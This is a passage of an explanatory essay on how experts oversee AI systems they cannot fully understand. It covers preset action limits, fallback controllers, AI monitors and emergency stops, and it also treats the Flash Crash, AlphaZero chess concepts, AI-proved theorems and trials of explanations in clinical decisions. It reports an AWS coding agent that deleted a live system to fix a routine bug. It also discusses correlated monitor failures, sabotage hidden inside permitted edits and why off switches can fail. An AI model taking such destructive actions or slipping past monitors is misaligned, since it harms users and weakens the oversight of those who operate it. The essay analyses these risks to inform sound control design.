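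Mitchell and colleagues argue that this work gradually makes people worse at it. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that operators lose their skills as automation improves, and so are least prepared when it fails. Their position paper relies on other people's studies and some users' own reports, so it is stronger on how oversight can decay than on how often it does. They recommend pausing deliberately at important moments, rotating reviewers and training them to notice fatigue. These measures could help someone who makes twenty decisions a day, but they wouldn't make it possible to review 86 million.

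### Understanding the boundary

Supporters of preset limits conclude that people need to understand what a fast system is allowed to do, but not how it chooses among those actions. The limits form an operating envelope, the set of actions the system may take without human approval and the conditions under which it may take them. An expert who knows the envelope can rule out any action outside it, even without being able to predict the system's next action.

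This is a narrower kind of understanding than the other responses aim for. It lets an expert correct the system by tightening its limits and justify the decision to use it, but it does not explain why the system refused a particular customer. Liu and Xu (2025) set a stricter standard in *Human-controllable AI*, where they hold that people control an AI system only if they understand how it makes decisions and can intervene effectively. But they would let AI handle low-risk routine tasks alone, and they note that autopilots long ago shifted pilots' work from carrying out details to setting boundaries.

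Limits set in advance have to cover destructive actions, even when the task is routine. In December 2025, a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, received a routine bug to fix. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which interrupted service for 13 hours (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026, *Signals in the Noise*).

To prevent such an accident, engineers would start by listing the permitted actions and blocking everything else. The agent might be allowed to read the code, edit a copy and run tests. The engineers should enforce the list outside the model, through the permissions on the agent's account, so that the agent can't delete the live system whatever its reasoning. An instruction in the prompt would be much weaker, because the model could misread or ignore it.

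Next, the people setting the limits would sort the agent's permitted actions by how easily someone could undo them. The agent can edit a copy freely, because the original survives, but might need approval to change the live system. If it takes 2,000 actions a day and only two are hard to reverse, a reviewer can spend an hour on each of those two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adds four criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow: how serious the consequences are, how quickly someone must act, whether anyone can verify the result, and whether an attacker might interfere.

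The engineers then choose conditions that stop the agent automatically, such as a jump in errors or an unusual number of changed files. Waiting for a person to notice these signs would delay the stop. Finally, the system records what it did and what information it had. Auditors can study this record at their own pace and use what they learn to tighten or relax the limits.

### A simple controller in reserve

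An automatic stop helps only if the system is safe once stopped. Software can usually pause, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Runtime assurance handles such cases by keeping a simple controller ready to take over. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

A complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes each command. A monitor predicts where that command would take the system. If the result would be unsafe, the monitor gives control to a simpler program, one short enough for engineers to verify mathematically:

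next state = f(x, u)

use u_complex if f(x, u_complex) is in R; otherwise use u_simple

Here x is the current state, u is a command and f is the engineers' model of how the system moves. R is the safe set, the states from which the simple controller can still keep the system out of danger. A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed is outside R even though it is undamaged, because no controller can prevent the crash. If the system starts in R, and the simple controller never takes it out of R, then it stays in R whatever the complex controller proposes.

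For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the rule can be very short. If the simple controller just brakes, the car needs a gap of at least

v × t + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t is the time between checks and a is how quickly the brakes slow it. At 30 metres a second, with a check every tenth of a second and brakes that remove 6 metres a second of speed each second, the car needs 3 + 75 = 78 metres. An engineer can verify this without knowing anything about the network that steers. But the guarantee depends on the model being right. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 153 metres, and a monitor that assumed a dry road would act far too late.

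In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with a similar safeguard, which overrides a human pilot instead of a complex controller. The system compares the aircraft's path with a map of the ground and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. It has saved pilots who had lost consciousness. Its designers had to understand flight and terrain, but not the pilot's thinking.

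Nobody can write a comparable formula for an agent that edits software, because "safe code" is not a region that engineers can calculate. Developers often use another AI model as the monitor instead. Ghanem points out that this second model may miss the same mistakes that the first one makes, especially if both learned from similar data. The chance that a flaw gets past both is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

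where b is the chance that the first model makes the mistake, t is the chance that the second one misses it, and E is the average over all tasks. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the tasks that defeat one model tend to defeat the other. Suppose the first model introduces a flaw in 10% of its changes and the second misses 10% of flaws in general. If the two failed independently, 1% of changes would contain a flaw that nobody caught. If the second misses 40% of the first one's flaws, the figure is 4%.

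Ghanem thinks different models, conventional analysis software and mathematical proofs can restore some independence. In the article, people still decide what the system should do, take responsibility for it and halt it as a last resort. Researchers have found that pairs of models make correlated mistakes, but nobody has yet measured this correlation across the whole process of building, defending and testing software.

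### Cooling a data centre

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators had to check each recommendation and carry it out, which took too much effort. In 2018 DeepMind and Google let the system control the cooling directly, with operators supervising it.

Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the most efficient settings that met its safety constraints. It discarded low-confidence actions. The software checked the chosen settings against limits that the operators had written, and a separate control system at the data centre checked them again. If anything failed, ordinary rules took over the cooling, and the operators could switch to those rules at any time.

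The energy savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over the first months. At least one operator learned from the system, which used cold winter weather to produce colder water than usual. People could let the networks use this method without first understanding how they had arrived at it, because the limits on temperature and pressure still applied.

Later tests suggest that the method works elsewhere, though sometimes with smaller gains. DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites in 2022. In 2024 Meta reported that a related method had cut the energy used by its data-centre fans by 20%. Cooling has two unusual advantages that financial markets lack: engineers know which temperatures servers can tolerate, and a building warms slowly enough for the backup rules to work.

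### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling that day because of worries about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

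High-frequency trading firms, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of the contracts and then began to sell them, often to each other. These sales raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 1.7% in those seconds, and hardly any buyers were left.

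At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to act when orders already in the system would push the price beyond a set range. The pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem, but it gave buyers time to return. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the selling program was still running.

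Individual shares kept falling. Many firms had set their own programs to stop when prices moved too far, and as these firms withdrew, buyers disappeared. Some trades then went through at placeholder prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000, which dealers had posted without expecting anyone to trade at them. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and it recovered most of the sudden fall within about twenty minutes. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

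The two market regulators published their main report on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. They gave the selling program a central role, which the Chicago exchange disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the same market. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but experts still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

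The selling program followed its instructions, as Samuel would have expected, but the people responsible for the market needed months to understand what had happened. The five-second pause worked before they understood it. But the trading firms' own pauses made matters worse, because a pause that protects one firm can remove the buyers that everyone else depends on.

### How regulators limit trading programs now

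Within weeks of the crash, American regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares. In 2013 they replaced these with price bands around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% above or below that average during most of the day, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds. Regulators also banned the placeholder quotes and made brokers check orders against preset financial limits before sending them to an exchange. Trading across the whole market now stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, as it did four times in March 2020.

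The new limits have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, the bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders then struggled to value a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading.

Most trading rules apply whether or not a program uses AI. Since 2018, European firms have been required to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately and to have monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. Their compliance staff need only "a general understanding" of how the trading programs work, but must be able to reach the people who can shut the programs down. This standard for staff is close to the idea of understanding the boundary.

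Under 2025 rules from India's market regulator, anyone who provides ordinary investors with a trading program whose logic is undisclosed must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed report on the program. If the provider changes the logic, the program needs a new registration. This addresses a weakness of trusting a program's past results, which may not apply after an update. An exchange can also shut off the orders from any one program.

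### Stopping an AI model

AI companies have begun to build emergency stops for their own models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's models have no internet access during training, and monitoring software automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. For other problems, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The models' output also stops if the central system fails.

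Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model is doing. An agent that acts every few seconds could take perhaps ten more actions before it stopped, while a system making 1,000 decisions a second would make 35,000. The 35 seconds also start only when a person or program decides to intervene, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem. This was Wiener's worry about people who don't know when to turn a machine off. The automatic stop for internet access avoids much of that delay because its condition is simple to detect. It is much harder to define such a condition for deception or subtle sabotage.

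People may also hesitate to stop a system they depend on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence and the difficulty of detection among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. A company can pause a research model for a week at some cost, but a hospital may be unable to stop the software that runs its wards unless it has a tested fallback, like the data centre's.

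### What limits miss and what they cost

People can set limits in advance only for dangers they foresee. The American market already had circuit breakers to halt trading in 2010, but their lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the index fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading so late in the afternoon. General-purpose agents are even harder to plan for, because developers cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people need to supervise agents as they run. OpenAI faces a similar difficulty with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as a goal, because each advance in capability brings new complexity.

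Defenders of envelopes reply that people can limit effects without foreseeing causes. A price band works whether a share falls because of a faulty program, a manipulator or bad news. A list of permitted actions blocks even actions that nobody imagined. This reply is convincing when the harm shows up in something that engineers measure, such as a price or a temperature. It is much weaker when a harmful action looks like a permitted one. An agent that is allowed to edit code can insert a security flaw, and no limit on the number of edits would reveal it. A person or another program has to examine the code, so engineers have to combine the envelope with testing and with tools for inspecting the model's internals.

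Small actions can also add up. If a system could refund customers up to $10 each without approval, 86.4 million $10 refunds in a day would cost $864 million, even though each was within the limit. Bollinger and colleagues found that operators lose track of an agent's accumulated actions and gradually give it more authority than they intended.

The obvious remedy is to have software limit the total as well as each action. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made about four million trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The account that collected the trades had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to a control that could stop the orders. Staff who tried to fix the program removed new code from the servers where it was working properly, which increased the losses. They had to understand the software to repair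 it, but an automatic cap would have worked even if nobody had found the fault. Caps are harder to set when the actions come from many independent agents, because no single owner sees the total.

Limits also reduce a system's value. DeepMind kept its cooling system within narrow bounds and accepted that this would reduce the energy savings. Monitoring takes extra computing power, and TechSpot reports estimates that OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much as the monitored models need to produce their output. Requiring human approval can reduce a system's value even more. Ghanem recounts that in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, programs found 54 of 63 planted software flaws under rules that banned human help. Waiting for approval at each step would have removed much of their advantage.

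The competition also suggests how to reduce the drawbacks of limits, since a program that searches a copy of the software can do little harm and needs few of them. Operators can start other systems within narrow bounds and widen those bounds as the record improves, provided they check that the record covers the new conditions. But a firm that restricts its own systems may lose business to one that doesn't. Price bands avoid this problem because they apply to every trader in the market. AI developers may face a common rule too, since American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

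## Whether experts can learn ideas that go beyond their own

People can use a system without following its reasoning if they rely on preset limits or its good track record. Whether they could learn to follow that reasoning is a separate question, and it matters most for systems that outperform every human expert.

In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised both him and the commentators. Players still discuss it as "move 37". The idea behind such a move may just be unfamiliar, so that strong players could learn it from good examples. The opacity would then be practical, since teaching would remove it. But if the idea depends on so many details at once that nobody could use it even after years of study, the opacity would be essential.

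Experts have some reason to expect common ground with AI systems. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its internal patterns and the concepts human players use. Ideas that people lack are harder to look for, because nobody has a name for them.

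### Searching AlphaZero for new chess ideas

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas that go beyond those of human experts and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses a move in two stages. A neural network assesses the position and suggests moves, and a search program then explores how the game might continue. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. The researchers assumed that if a concept lay behind the preferred line, it would be more active along that line than along the others. They also assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, as a probe does. In outline, they looked for a list of numbers v, one for each activation in a layer, by solving

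minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the list at the same point in a rejected line. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small forces most of the numbers in v to zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. The search supplies the comparison, so the method, unlike a probe, needs no labelled examples and can find concepts that nobody has described.

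The method also finds many useless ideas, including some that chess players already knew well and others that fitted only a single position. The researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since any idea that separated them was probably advanced. They then applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on one concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and a short course of this training could replace at least 10,000 steps of ordinary self-play. The filter removed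 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on grandmasters' games and on AlphaZero's own games, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept from each set:

novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty score stayed above zero however many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The novelty score has a weakness because it measures only what appears in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. An idea could therefore score as novel even if a grandmaster knew it well but had never had occasion to play it.

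### Four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a verbal explanation or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

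| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, which implies 7 of 16 puzzles and a total of 24 of 52. With either score, that player solved only one more puzzle than before.

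One of the puzzles illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, which made the seemingly wasteful detour worthwhile. A few moves later, White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

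Chess players know every part of this plan, including the standard idea of provoking a weakness, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. The player went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four, and could explain why another of AlphaZero's moves was useful, though the player called part of the plan "not natural". The idea seems to have been unfamiliar rather than impossible to learn.

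The experiment is still weak evidence, and Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept. It tested only four grandmasters and had no control group, although the researchers had compared AI students who studied a concept with AI students who studied random positions. Some of the grandmasters' improvement could have come from practice, from easier puzzles in the last phase, or from a general lesson that the right answer would look strange. The researchers mention this last possibility but think players at this level are less open to such a hint because they already look for odd moves.

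An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so players got no credit for finding a different good move. They could also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's style without becoming better at chess. Nobody tested whether the players kept the ideas or used them in their own games.

The players' average gain is also less certain than the paper reports. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and stayed level on three, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain seven times its likely chance variation. But 13 whole-number changes with that pattern and average must have a standard error of at least about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 times its standard error. A gain of that size is still unlikely to be pure luck.

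The researchers had discarded the concepts that an AI student could not learn from examples, so even a perfect result would have covered only ideas that people were likely to be able to learn. That was sensible for a first attempt at teaching. But the study can therefore establish only that people can learn some of AlphaZero's new ideas, and cannot estimate how many they are unable to learn.

Go offers a much larger test, since players have trained with superhuman programs since about 2017. Shin and colleagues concluded in 2023 that professionals now make better decisions than they did before these programs. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player, interprets the same data as showing very little effect in the 2025 blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* Better moves alone would not show that players had learned the programs' ideas, because a player can memorise a program's opening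 moves without knowing the reasons for them.

The difference matters when a person has to finish what a machine began. In KQED's *The Problem with Having a Superhuman Teammate (with Jon Kleinberg)*, Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, discusses how a brilliant AI partner can leave people with tasks they cannot complete. A player who copied AlphaZero's bishop detour and then missed the queen sacrifice would have gained little from the detour.

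### Proofs that are certain before anyone understands them

A proof checker such as Lean can test every step of a mathematical argument against fixed logical rules, whereas in chess nobody can prove that AlphaZero's move is best. In 2026, AI systems began to produce checked proofs of famous conjectures, often before anyone understood the proofs. A mathematician could then be certain that a statement was true without knowing why.

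The time experts take to understand such ideas has varied a great deal. One of the quickest cases was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture is that if a formula's inputs are all 0 or 1 and its output varies appreciably, at least one input must have an appreciable influence on the output. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced on 6 November that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had found a proof. The proof shows that a formula of degree d always has an input with an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

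Two days later, Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reported that other experts had gone through and understood the proof, and that four researchers had already written an exposition. PSI had told Aaronson of the result several weeks earlier, so the work may have taken weeks rather than days. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself, and joked that he was no longer an expert on the conjecture that bears his name.

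Aaronson still understood what the theorem was for. In 2009 he and Ambainis had shown that, if the conjecture was true, an ordinary computer could imitate a quantum computer on most random inputs to a yes-or-no problem. It would read the most influential input, then the next, until the remaining inputs hardly mattered. Experts can therefore use a theorem correctly before they understand its proof, if they understand its statement.

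The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has been harder to understand. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, beating the standard approximations even slightly is as hard as solving problems for which nobody expects a fast method. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October with 371 other results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that people had understood almost none of the 372 results.

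Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, described her first evening with the paper in messages on her husband Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied and scattered related claims throughout the text. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for the main properties of one component, it pieced them together from those claims.

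That part of the difficulty was practical, and an evening's work with a good assistant began to resolve it. The central construction was difficult in a different way. It is a new kind of code, a scheme for spreading information over many symbols, which the proof builds recursively. Moshkovitz called it "alien craziness". She still suspected that a proof might exist using a more natural code that specialists already knew, which would mean the theorem does not require such a strange construction.

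The most extreme example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalised version of it. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than 16 years. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to take years to distil and reconstruct the proof's ideas, and thinks they won't be satisfied until they have.

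They are dissatisfied because they want to know which ideas made the proof work, so that they can use them elsewhere, not because they doubt the theorem. The mathematician Bessis (2026) begins the essay *The fall of the theorem economy* with William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. A Lean certificate does give strong evidence that a result is reliable. Aaronson notes that no AI result with one had needed a retraction by then, while several without one had. For experts using a decision system, a certificate lets them check a result but does not help them predict where the method will work next.

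Most decision systems cannot have certificates like these, because nobody can state a prediction such as "this patient will develop sepsis" as a theorem. Mathematicians can wait years for an explanation because they already know the answer is correct. A doctor who receives an equally strange recommendation does not have that assurance.

### The fear of losing touch with science

Some scientists expect the gap to widen until people can no longer close it. *The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 essay by the computational biologist Carter, focuses more on the discoveries AI models produce than on how the models work inside. Carter argues that AI systems doing science would have no reason to use human concepts. If they began to work mainly with each other, their ideas might change faster than people could follow, and useful results could go unused among millions of others that no institution had the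 means to assess.

Carter supports this with the history of chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers in a tournament. By 2017, AlphaZero played so well that a human partner had nothing to add. Carter thinks scientists are now in the brief middle period, when people and machines do better together than apart.

The comparison makes it plausible that human scientists will contribute less to discovery, but it doesn't show that they will understand less. Chess players can no longer help the best programs, but they still learn from them, and Carter credits engines with making today's top grandmasters stronger than any earlier generation. The other evidence is weaker. Carter points to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, where some agents stopped using English, but concedes that it was much closer to junk than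 to science.

Carter also holds that people cannot deploy a discovery they cannot interpret. This depends on how much interpretation they need. Doctors have prescribed aspirin, lithium and Carter's own example, the diabetes drug metformin, for decades without fully knowing how they work. As a remedy, Carter proposes a "translation layer" of AI systems that would explain findings rather than make them. Moshkovitz's evening with Astra was a small example of this. These systems would need checking too, although in mathematics a reader can verify each step of an explanation.

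Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen studies the use of AI in physics. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a book extract by Grace Huckins, he expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, probably in the near future. He finds this unacceptable because physics aims to understand everything from first principles, and he calls the prospect the "dystopia of future science". But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to understand.

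The same article raises a doubt about extending the AlphaZero study to science, where there is no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle. A grandmaster can use an idea without being able to state it, but scientists expect to explain their methods to colleagues. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) describes a useful conception of understanding that includes this requirement. On this view, someone who understands a system can describe its features, communicate them so that others can reconstruct them and, where possible, control the system. The grandmasters' scores are evidence that they could use the ideas, but only a little commentary suggests that they could pass them on.

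Ting and colleagues also think that understanding comes in degrees and depends on its purpose. They recall that twenty years ago some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied on simulations, believing that real theory meant solving equations exactly. Most astronomers now accept simulations as part of how they understand galaxies, and opaque AI models could gain acceptance in the same way. Krenn might reply, with some justification, that astronomers had lowered their standard. Simulations also differ from trained networks, because the people who wrote the simulations chose the physics in them, whereas nobody chose what a trained network contains.

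### Ideas that have no short description

A more general argument for pessimism comes from the theory of information. Some regularities may be so complicated that no short account of them exists, and people can only understand short accounts. In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov gave this idea an exact form. The complexity of a string of digits x is

K(x) = length of the shortest program that outputs x

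A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Most strings can't be shortened much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but only 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 programs shorter than n − 10 digits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can have a description that saves more than ten digits. The rest are nearly incompressible, so any description that conveys one of them must be almost as long as the string itself.

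This proves that most possible strings are incompressible, but it does not follow that useful AI systems are. A model is useful when it predicts new cases from old ones, and it can do so only if they share some regularity. Neither a person nor a neural network can learn to predict the next digit of a truly random string, for example. The same regularity that allows prediction makes a shorter description possible.

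The reply narrows the pessimists' case but does not refute it, because a description can be much shorter than the data and still be far too long for a person to grasp. For example, a rule that takes up ten million binary digits and accounts for 100 million yes-or-no outcomes would compress them tenfold, but written out as text it would fill about 200,000 words. An expert could look up any part of it but could not keep the whole in mind.

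A short description does not guarantee understanding either. AlphaZero has a fairly short one, since anyone with the rules of chess, its training program and the same random starting numbers could in principle produce it again. A grandmaster would learn nothing from this description, because getting from it to a good move takes an enormous amount of computation. Charles Bennett named this property "logical depth" in 1988. It seems to explain better than incompressibility why human experts fail to understand such systems, and more computing power or better concepts can sometimes reduce the time needed to get from the description to a move.

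The right concepts can make an explanation much shorter. Bessis recalls that one of his best theorems needed only a few pages once he had the right preliminary ideas, which were even easier. People can also understand a system at one level but not at another. Nobody could list the positions of all the molecules in a balloon, but the law relating the gas's pressure, volume and temperature fits on one line.

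The pessimists would also struggle to prove their case about any particular system. Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent set of axioms has a limit beyond which it cannot establish that a given string is complex. For a large enough model, mathematicians might therefore never be able to rule out a shorter description that nobody had found. Someone who calls a system essentially opaque is usually predicting that future researchers will not understand it, and the argument from incompressibility gives that prediction little support.

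### Evidence that could settle it

A better version of the AlphaZero study would randomly divide strong players into two groups. Both would study AlphaZero's solutions, but only one group's puzzles would share a concept. If the concept group did better on new puzzles, practice and a greater willingness to play odd moves could not explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, the researchers would need roughly 390 answers per group, or 33 players solving 12 puzzles each. They would need more if each player's answers were correlated. The study could recruit grandmasters, since there are too few world champions.

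The researchers should have a separate engine judge the moves, so that players get credit for good alternatives, and should test the players again some months later. They should also include some of the concepts that AI students failed to learn. If grandmasters could learn a fair number of those, then the filter that excluded them was too strict, and people can learn more than the original study could show.

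Mathematics already offers a larger sample. Someone could record, for each of the 372 results from October and those that followed, how long it took before a person who had not worked on the proof could explain it to others. The early cases will be misleading because experts start with the most approachable proofs. The proofs that take longer to understand will be more informative, especially if good mathematicians with AI assistants work on them for years and make no progress.

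A stricter test is whether people can then do something new with an idea, such as use the code from the Unique Games proof to solve another problem without a machine's help. One success would show that this idea was only unfamiliar. Failures would be harder to interpret, since another explanation might work. But if people kept failing with the longest proofs while succeeding with shorter ones, Krenn's prediction would begin to look right for at least part of science.

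## Whether explanations help experts decide and catch errors

Few experts get to study an AI system the way the grandmasters studied AlphaZero. A doctor or loan officer receives one recommendation at a time and has to accept or reject it, often within minutes. People who demand intelligible systems usually have this decision in mind, and hope that an expert who sees the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong.

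Experiments can test whether explanations help experts decide and catch errors. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has called the idea that people can oversee algorithms effectively "an uninterrogated assumption". In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues quote him and argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures the public when nobody has measured what the human contributes.

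*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Explanations help experts catch errors only if they reduce over-reliance. A rise in overall accuracy does not show this, because it could come from reduced under-reliance instead.

### How accuracy can rise while experts catch fewer errors

Suppose an AI system gives the right advice in 90 of 100 cases. When experts reject its advice, they decide the case themselves and are right 60% of the time. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice.

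| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 of 90 | 85.5 of 90 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Right answers after rejecting advice | 60% of 23 = 13.8 | 60% of 6.5 = 3.9 |
| Total right answers | 85.8 | 89.4 |

With the explanations, the experts reject only two of the system's ten errors, down from five. Their accuracy still rises because they agree more often with a system that is usually right, so a hospital that measured only accuracy would call the explanations a success. The system alone would score 90, so the hospital could do slightly better by removing the experts. Experts who accepted all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice would score 96, but they could approach that score only by getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

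The explanations reduce the experts' mistakes from 7.2 to 1.8 in cases that the system got right, but increase them from 7 to 8.8 in cases that it got wrong. They therefore do more harm than good if a mistake of the second kind is more than three times as harmful as one of the first. That could be true if the experts are there mainly to stop rare but disastrous errors.

### What experiments had found by 2024

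In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. People who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone. They could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. Seeing the score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. In a companion study, Green and Chen presented the score in several ways, including one with an explanation. People did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better, no matter how the score was presented.

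Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a weighted sum of two inputs with all its weights, while others saw more inputs or no weights. Those who saw the two-input model with its weights were better at predicting its estimates. But they did not follow those estimates more closely, and people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

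This result complicates Rudin's case for readable models. The participants understood the model better, in that they could predict its output, but they were worse at checking it. Someone busy following a calculation may not ask whether its answer makes sense for the apartment.

The participants in both projects were laypeople, but clinicians had similar difficulty. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked what had caused it. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when image explanations showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with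 them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, so clinicians who knew this had evidence of the bias, but most did not use it. An explanation can therefore show accurately what a model relies on and still not help the person who reads it.

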